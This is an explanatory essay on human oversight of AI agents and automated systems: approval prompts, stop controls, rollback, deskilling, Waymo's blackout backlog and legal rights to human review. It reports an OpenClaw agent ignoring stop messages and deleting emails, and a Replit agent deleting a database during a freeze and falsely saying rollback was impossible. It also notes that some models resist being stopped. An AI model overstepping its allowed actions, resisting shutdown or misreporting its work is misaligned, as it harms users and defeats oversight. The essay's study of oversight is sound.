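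*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people caught far more overreach than Anthropic's testers did. Participants who had to decide on every action approved only 40.3% of those that exceeded the agent's task. They may have been more alert because each of them faced seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers faced one. Writing rules in advance did not help. In the initial sample, people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided each time, though the rule-writing group had only 16 people.

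Many developers know the risks of agents but still approve their actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 73% knew of at least one incident or worrying practice involving agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Perhaps they expect to catch mistakes when they read the code, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

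Users can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

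Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That seems plausible, but experienced users may also have harder tasks, and people who dislike the product stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 7%, they wanted to do the next step themselves. The common reasons don't include preventing harm as a separate category, so we can learn little from these figures about how often people stop a dangerous action.

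The agent can also stop to ask a question, and on the most complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. But an agent that is confidently wrong, as with the refund total, won't ask, so the user has to be watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than people could maintain close attention in the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited.

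### Does supervising an agent wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor has to follow the agent's plans, tool calls and results, which arrive faster than she can read them. She needs attention, an up-to-date picture of the task and enough expertise to recognise a mistake. Like Bainbridge, they argue that she loses all three as she leaves more to the machine.

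They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and hide complications, leaving the next supervisor with even less information.

The best-supported part of this argument is that attention fades during a session. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this, although people who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said their attention to the agent was limited or had declined. However, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more silent errors in the second half of their session, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Users rarely get such feedback on permission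 requests, because they may not learn for days that they approved a bad command.

A lasting loss of ability is a bigger claim, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely on older automation research, studies of other work such as colonoscopy and essay writing, and developers' own accounts. They also cite research on coding agents, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Those developers took a risky shortcut, but the research doesn't show that they supervised any better before they had agents.

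A direct test would plant errors in agents' work, measure how many of the errors people catch, and repeat this after several months. It would include a comparison group that had not used agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study. Self-reports can't replace it, because Dissanayake and colleagues found in 12 interviews that people can later describe supervising less closely but may not notice it at the time. Anthropic's finding that interruptions rise with experience is slight evidence against a lasting decline, though people could be interrupting more often and still missing the errors that matter.

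The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. It requires developers to train on approvals without checking them against anything else. When people approve 97% of requests, approval is a poor guide to which actions were good.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The comparison isn't very reassuring anyway, since Google's users hardly ever open the sources behind an AI answer.

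The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, rotating people between tasks, reviewing related changes together, and planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. Anthropic's vendor planted errors once, and an employer could do it regularly to check whether attention is slipping and to give supervisors the feedback that permission requests lack. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

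### Approving the exact action

Suppose a user approves a payment of $400 to a supplier, and the agent then calls the payment tool with $4,000. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have followed instructions that somebody hid in a web page it read. If the approval is only a "yes" in the conversation, the software cannot detect that the amount changed.

In Wu and colleagues' dashboard prototype, the software stores each approval as a fingerprint of the tool's name and its exact arguments, which for the payment would include the recipient and the amount. Before running a call, the software compares it with the approved fingerprint and refuses to run it if the two differ. The model can't get around this check by writing that the user has agreed, because the software keeps the approval outside the conversation.

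The user also has to see the whole action. In February 2026, the open-source project OpenClaw (2026), whose agent takes instructions through chat apps, fixed a flaw that could let a hidden command run under misleading approval text. Many complete approval requests are still hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line.

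A complete and unchanged command can still do something unexpected. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the file setup.py contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them, and automatic approval contributed to 80. To tie an approval to what such a command does, the software would also have to fingerprint the script and ask again if the script changed.

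Another solution is to run the command first and judge its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in a *sandbox*, an environment where it can't affect anything outside. An automated approver receives a report of what the command did, and Caper then keeps the changes or rolls them back. With Caper, 7.8% of tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool ended in a harmful outcome, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions of those tasks. But Caper can't test sending an email this way, because a sent message has already left the sandbox.

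### When the agent doesn't stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Tom's Hardware reports that Yue ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes there.

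According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. The need for her approval had existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so nothing then stopped the agent from deleting.

OpenClaw had a stop command that worked outside the model. But the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software previously recognised only "/stop" and six single words, including "stop" and "abort", and only when the word was the entire message. If Yue's version had this list, it passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as ordinary conversation, though "STOP" alone would have ended the run. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her phrases. OpenClaw's web page also had a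 Stop button, but she was trying to stop the agent from her phone.

An ordinary message is a weak way to stop an agent. In OpenClaw's current default setting, the software doesn't pass the message on until it next calls the model, so a command that is already running continues. The model then has to interpret the message correctly and act on it. A stop control outside the model ends the loop that carries out tool calls, and it works even if the model has lost or misread its instructions. In tests, some models have also resisted being stopped.

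Even a stop that works outside the model may not halt everything the agent has started. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end a background process, which makes them depend on the model again. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the documentation for a smaller agent's emergency stop, lists network requests already sent among the stop's limits, so a user can prevent further emails but can't recall one that has gone out.

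### The rollback that worked

Yue may have been able to undo the damage, since the agent's commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, also had a way to undo the damage his agent caused, but the agent told him he didn't.

In July 2025, Lemkin was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but on July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted "our entire database" (quoted in SFist, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently left the agent with access to the live database, so it would work only if the model complied, much like Yue's instruction to wait.

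The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also covers database changes. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still mentions "significant data loss". However, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a report, based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, that also says the data was recovered but credits Replit with the recovery.

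Lemkin could reverse the deletion but almost didn't, because he relied on the agent that had caused it for information about the undo function. SFist notes that the agent had also fabricated reports and data. Its later explanation that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than its claim about the rollback. A visible list of checkpoints, generated by the platform without the model, would have shown him what he could restore.

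Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If the last checkpoint is from the morning, undoing one deletion in the afternoon can erase a day's work.

Undo works well for files because the software controls every copy that matters. A sent email is on someone else's server, and the recipient may already have read it. A payment changes the records of at least one bank, and getting the money back usually means asking the recipient to pay it back.

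| Action | Can the user undo it? | What helps beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing or deleting a file | Yes, if the software saved a copy | Automatic checkpoints |
| Moving an email to the trash | Usually, for a limited time | No permission to empty the trash |
| Sending an email | No, she can only send a correction | Drafts, or a delay before sending |
| Paying a supplier | Only if the bank or the supplier cooperates | A spending limit and exact approval |
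| Revealing a password | No, but she can change it | Keeping it out of the agent's reach |

### Fewer prompts, less access

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that irreversible actions always require approval and that reversible ones generally go ahead without it. This could remove most approval requests, since Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would request approval about four times, which is few enough for a person to read each request properly.

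Claude classified the calls in that sample, and nearly half were for software engineering, where files are easy to restore. An agent that answers email would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. It could draft ten replies and let the user read and send them together.

Reversibility also depends on the setup. The guide lists deleting a file as irreversible, which is true only if nobody has kept a copy. It treats reading files and searching the web as reversible, but an agent that reads a password and then includes it in a web search can't undo the disclosure.

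A sandbox can prevent this by cutting off the network, but then the agent can't send the replies either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox also takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. Auto mode avoids some of that work by having a classifier decide which actions to allow, but this makes the user depend on a second AI.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

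Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Judging by how its testers did, this will work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Anthropic also argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but Mitchell and colleagues, who worry much more about agents, also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

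Limiting an agent's access doesn't always make it less useful. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so an agent that could read her inbox but not delete anything could have done the whole job, even after it lost her instruction to wait.

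## Does a fallback still work after long disuse or under heavy demand?

After Summer Yue shut down her AI agent, she could go back to sorting her email by hand, which takes little skill and no staff. Fallbacks in hospitals, cockpits and taxi fleets need people who have kept their skills, enough of them on duty, and equipment that works without the AI. All three can deteriorate while the AI works well, often without anyone noticing.

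### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known medical evidence. The researchers studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot bowel growths at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

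| Colonoscopies | Number | Found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| In the three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| In the three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

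The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme around the same time, in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and the doctors may have hurried because they had more patients.

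Chance may also explain some of the fall. The rate fell furthest at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, as one would expect if that centre's first three months had been unusually good. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue that the doctors' skills would not have drifted much for other reasons, but it also counts against real forgetting. Their explanation is that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That seems more plausible than forgetting, and a loss of motivation and focus would probably be easier to reverse.

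A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Three got worse and three got better. These results are hard to reconcile with a lasting fall as large as the Polish one. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI and afterwards returned to about their starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

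Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant for judging a fallback, though, because a doctor whose AI breaks down will have been using it until then. An average over many months could also hide worse performance in the first week.

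### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and diagnosing problems without the navigation systems.

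So a few minutes of hand-flying on a clear day may exercise the skill that fades least. This is also bad news for people who use AI at a desk, because nearly everything they hand over is mental work. A manager who stops writing SQL for two years is more like a pilot who has lost track of his position than one who can still hold a heading.

All these people had learned the job before they handed part of it over. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The results don't show how well someone who had trained with AI from the first day would manage without it, and such people will eventually make up most of the staff.

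### San Francisco goes dark

A fallback that depends on skilled people can fail if there are too few of them. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these employees give advice that the car's software can use or reject, and they don't drive the cars.

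Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

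Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were related to dark signals, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to go and retrieve the car.

Emergency services had their own fallback, a Waymo hotline, which failed at the same time. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 911 dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

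According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. This was a common-mode failure, since one event overloaded the separate channels that the cars and the dispatchers used to reach Waymo. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

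### How a backlog grows

Suppose 20 operators can each handle 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total. If cars send 1,500 requests in one hour, 900 are still waiting when the hour ends, and clearing them takes another 90 minutes even if no more come. If the requests arrive at a steady rate, the average wait is 45 minutes and the last car waits 90 minutes.

Usually more requests do come, and the operators can work on the backlog only with whatever capacity is left over.

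| New requests per hour after the surge | Time to clear the 900 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 hours |
| 300 | 3 hours |
| 500 | 9 hours |
| 600 | Never |

The backlog from one hour of very heavy demand can take nine more hours to clear, even at a company that looks well run. If its operators normally handle 500 requests an hour and are busy five-sixths of the time, they have room for only 100 more an hour to work through the backlog.

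Acting early helps a lot. If the company notices after 20 minutes and stops new requests, 500 have arrived and the operators have answered 200, so the remaining 300 take half an hour. Sorting the queue helps too. If 30 of the waiting cars are blocking ambulances or fire engines, the operators can take those first and deal with them in three minutes.

Real backlogs can be worse than this. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car may receive an answer and still be unable to move. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. This timing is consistent with a backlog, although general gridlock would also explain it.

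This example helps explain Waymo's later changes. The company added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. It also told the March hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling urgent problems first. It declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

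Marking a blackout shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. This may be the right decision, since the cars crossed many dark signals that day and Waymo describes the checks as a precaution from its early deployment. But it helps only with dark signals. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco in July 2026. In November, the company paused its service there again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

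### How a manual route withers

A manual route can also disappear because too few people use it, since most of its costs are fixed. Suppose a benefits office spends $120,000 a year on two clerks who process paper applications. With 10,000 applications, each costs $12. If nearly everyone switches to an AI assistant and only 200 people still use paper, each application costs $600, and the office may close the paper route to save money. It then has no fallback when the assistant fails and all 10,000 people might need the clerks.

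The evidence for that argument about incentives is uneven, and it is clearest for staff. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. An ordinary taxi has a driver who can deal with a dark traffic light, but Waymo's agents can serve only a small part of the fleet at once. This human capacity did not decay, since the company never planned to have a driver in each car. San Francisco's firefighters and police made up some of the shortfall, and city officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relies on them too much to move its cars.

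Underlying data has been lost in at least one clear case, when Nabla's transcription tool erased the recordings that clinicians could have checked. For written procedures, the worry is mostly a forecast. A chemical plant may keep its manual for running without AI while fewer and fewer of its operators have ever followed it. This is plausible but hard to measure.

Source websites could become a weaker fallback as more people rely on AI answers. Google users click less when they see an AI answer, and a site funded by advertising loses income with each lost visit. If enough sites close, there will be fewer pages for AI answers to link to and for people who avoid the AI to find. But the click data don't show that sites are closing for this reason, and in the Washington Post's experiment, readers who got AI answers read slightly more articles.

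### What readiness costs

Aviation regulators' main remedy is practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022) covers training in manual flight, and a draft quoted in AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* urged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand. Practising with passengers on board carries some risk, which a committee advising the FAA wanted airlines to assess formally first. EASA, the European regulator, tells airlines to consider workload, weather and traffic when deciding when pilots should practise. Pilots will therefore practise mostly in easy conditions and need a simulator for hard ones.

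In the Polish study, nearly half of the examinations after the AI arrived were done without it, which is far more manual work than any hospital would schedule as training. If AI caused the drop, this much regular practice was not enough to prevent it, and if something else did, hospitals have less need to schedule sessions without AI. Such sessions may still help if doctors get feedback on what they missed, which routine examinations rarely provide.

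Drills test individual skill and also show whether anyone answers the phone. San Francisco wants regulators to make driverless-car companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with the city, on paper and, where the city asks, on the road. A road exercise takes cars and emergency crews out of service for a few hours. A tabletop exercise takes fewer resources, but might not have revealed that a hotline leaves callers on hold.

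A drill is useful only if the company fixes the problems it reveals. The city had already had an unplanned test of the same hotline on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting effective help, until the mayor texted Waymo.

Keeping staff in reserve is the most direct remedy and probably the most expensive. Answering all 1,500 requests in the example as they arrive would take 50 operators instead of 20. If the extra 30 cost $40 an hour each and are on duty around the clock, the company pays about $10.5 million a year for people who are usually idle. On-call staff would cost much less. If they join half an hour into the surge, the backlog peaks at 450 requests and clears 18 minutes after the surge ends, instead of 90. But they would have to keep practicing a job they seldom do. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that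 soldiers have the same problem with tasks they may never perform for real.

Reserve staff also need a working connection to the cars, because a shorter queue doesn't help a car that can't reach an operator. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights.

California has since required companies to respond to hotline calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*. Any company can do that when few calls are coming in, so the rule will matter only if the state enforces it when demand is highest.

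The last option is to limit how many systems can need help at once. If each car in a blackout sends two confirmation requests an hour, 750 cars produce the 1,500 requests in the example, and 20 operators can keep up with only 300 cars. A permanent limit of 300 would keep the queue short but take 450 cars off the road even on days without a blackout. California's new rules let the state restrict fleet size when public safety requires it, according to the trucking site CDLLife.

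A temporary limit costs much less. When requests for help start to rise, the company can tell most of its cars to park and then bring them back a few at a time, as Waymo eventually did. This works best if cars can reach the kerb without human help, because a parked car can wait 90 minutes for an operator without blocking an ambulance.

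## Does a right to reach a human give people a way around an automated decision?

When a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance, the person waiting for it had not chosen to depend on a driverless car. Loan applicants don't choose their bank's scoring software either, and travellers don't choose the cameras at the airport. These people can't switch the AI off, so they have a way around it only if the organisation offers one or the law requires it.

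Suppose a freelance designer wants a loan, and her bank's website uses software that scores each applicant and refuses anyone below a cut-off. Before she applies, she could ask for a loan officer to assess her instead, which is an *opt-out*. If a chatbot takes her through the form and none of its questions fits her irregular income, she could ask to speak to a person. If the software refuses her, she could ask for a person to review the refusal. Only the opt-out keeps the software out of the decision. A reviewer usually starts from the software's answer, and the designer has to suspect a mistake before she asks for a review.

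The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covered all of this under a principle called "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". It had no legal force, and the most important rules now are European, British and Californian.

### What the law gives people

| Rule | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions that usually come with a right to human intervention | In force, with a reform under negotiation |
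| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human intervention on request after a fully automated decision | In force since February 2026 |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 on financial services sold at a distance | A person on request when a company sells through online tools such as chatbots | Applies since June 19, 2026 |
| California's regulations on automated decisions | An opt-out, or an appeal to a person | Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027 |
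| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Staff who can override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. It allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Refusing consent therefore lets a loan applicant opt out only if the bank has no other legal ground for automating the decision.

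The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies an obvious defence, and the best-known case on the article, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), tested a version of it. A German lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders make the actual decisions.

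The German court that referred the case saw a gap in that argument. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision because it hadn't made it, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. This applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract, National Law Review reports. The academic blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so the same score might not count as a decision if lenders gave it little weight. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

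The ruling helps, but the applicant may still not reach anyone who both understands the score and can grant the loan. An employee at SCHUFA can find and correct a wrong record but can't grant the loan. A loan officer at the bank can grant it but may not know why the score is low. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the SCHUFA employee has epistemic access and the loan officer has causal power.

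Putting a person into the process can also reduce the applicant's rights. If a bank employee uses the score but genuinely decides each application herself, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Article 22 gives the applicant no right to a second opinion. If the employee approves whatever the software suggests, the article should still apply, since European regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. But the applicant can't tell from the letter she gets which of these happened.

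### Fewer bans, more requests

Article 22 may soon become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be written as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and feared that human intervention would become a formality.

EU member states have resisted part of this by keeping the prohibition in their compromise text, according to a Council of the EU note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But the June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

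At present the designer can argue that her bank doesn't *need* to automate loan decisions, because loan officers made them for decades. The draft's clarification would remove that argument. She would keep her right to human intervention, but a person would look at her case only if she asked.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can start once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl expects that position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing article remains in force until the two sides agree.

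Britain has already made a larger change by lifting its general ban on fully automated decisions. Under the 2025 Act, the ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about fully automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which should make token approval harder to defend.

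California comes closest to a real opt-out. Its regulations cover decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare when software replaces human decision-making. Software counts as replacing it unless a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. But a business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal, because they then need a separate manual process only for people who are unhappy with the result, rather than for everyone who opts out.

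Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, gives powers to the staff who oversee a system but none to the people it assesses. Providers must design high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and recruitment software, so that an overseer can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system with a button or similar control. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Our designer would benefit only if a bank employee noticed her case and chose to act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to the dates in the table.

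Most of these rules let people reach a human on request, usually after the software has decided. This is cheaper for organisations than offering a true alternative to the software, and it may be all anyone wants for a routine decision. But the person affected by the decision has to start the process, and they are the worst placed to spot an error.

### Refusing a face scan

At many American airport security checkpoints, a camera compares the traveller's face with the photo on her identity document. The Transportation Security Administration lets travellers decline this in advance and have an officer compare the two by eye.

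The alternative is highly independent for this one task, because the officer doesn't need the algorithm's answer. But the officer still scans the document, and the equipment still looks up the traveller's screening status in a government system, so refusing the photograph doesn't help someone whose name wrongly matches a watch list.

Travellers have to learn about the option before they reach the front of the line. In *Facial Recognition* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office examined a separate programme that Customs and Border Protection runs for international travellers. It found that notices were sometimes missing, and some were out of date or didn't fully explain how to opt out. At one Las Vegas gate, a sign said the agency kept photographs of US citizens for up to 14 days, while a sign at another gate said 12 hours.

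This evidence is old, and the agencies may have improved their signs since. But even a perfect sign wouldn't remove the pressure on a traveller who has a few seconds to decide, with an officer telling her to look at the camera and a queue behind her. A low refusal rate therefore wouldn't show that travellers are happy with the scan.

The opt-out also depends on the traveller's citizenship. A federal rule that took effect in December 2025 lets the border agency require photographs from nearly all non-citizens who enter or leave the country, while US citizens can still ask for a manual check.

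### Reaching a person who can't help

In customer service, people mostly want to get past a chatbot once it has failed them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) describes customers stuck in "doom loops", in which a bank's chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. Complaints come from people with a grievance, so they don't show how common this is. The models behind chatbots have also improved a great deal since 2023, and better models can solve more problems without help, but they can't connect a customer to a person unless the bank has provided a way to do so.

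The human a person reaches must also be able to help. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while booking flights after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept such claims after travel.

Moffatt later reached a human employee, who admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. He still didn't get his refund. He had to go to a tribunal in British Columbia, which ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

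Air Canada's defence relied partly on a fallback channel, a link in the chatbot's answer to the correct policy. The tribunal replied that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. That seems right, because people rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. If a link excused a wrong answer, companies could add links and leave customers to pay for every chatbot mistake.

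The new EU rule on financial services covers access to a person in more detail than that person's powers. When a trader uses online tools, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract, and it must be in the same language as the trader's pre-contract information. After the contract has begun, the right applies only "in justified cases". The designer could ask someone to explain a loan before she took it. If the bank's software froze her account a year later, she might have to argue that her case was justified before she could reach anyone, unless another law gave her access to a person.

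*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) reports that AI software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, but patients don't learn that it was used and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. Health programmes can use the software without a trained reader on site, which is its main attraction where radiologists are scarce. The paper describes a similar lack of recourse for patients in Zambia, where AI screens for tuberculosis and for eye disease caused by diabetes.

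A false alarm in this setting leads to further tests, which often expose the mistake. Patients whom the software wrongly clears go home untreated and may infect others. They most need a second opinion but have the least reason to request one, because the software found no sign of disease.

Brown and Yamoah propose that human override should be a basic requirement for such systems, but acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region experience these decisions. The shortage of staff is a harder problem. If a clinic introduced the software because it had no radiologist, a right to a radiologist's opinion may mean a long wait or a journey to another town, and a strict requirement could end the screening. A clinic could instead send a distant radiologist a sample of cleared X-rays, along with the images of anyone whose cough persists. This would catch some missed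 cases without depending on patients to complain.

### How often does a review change the decision?

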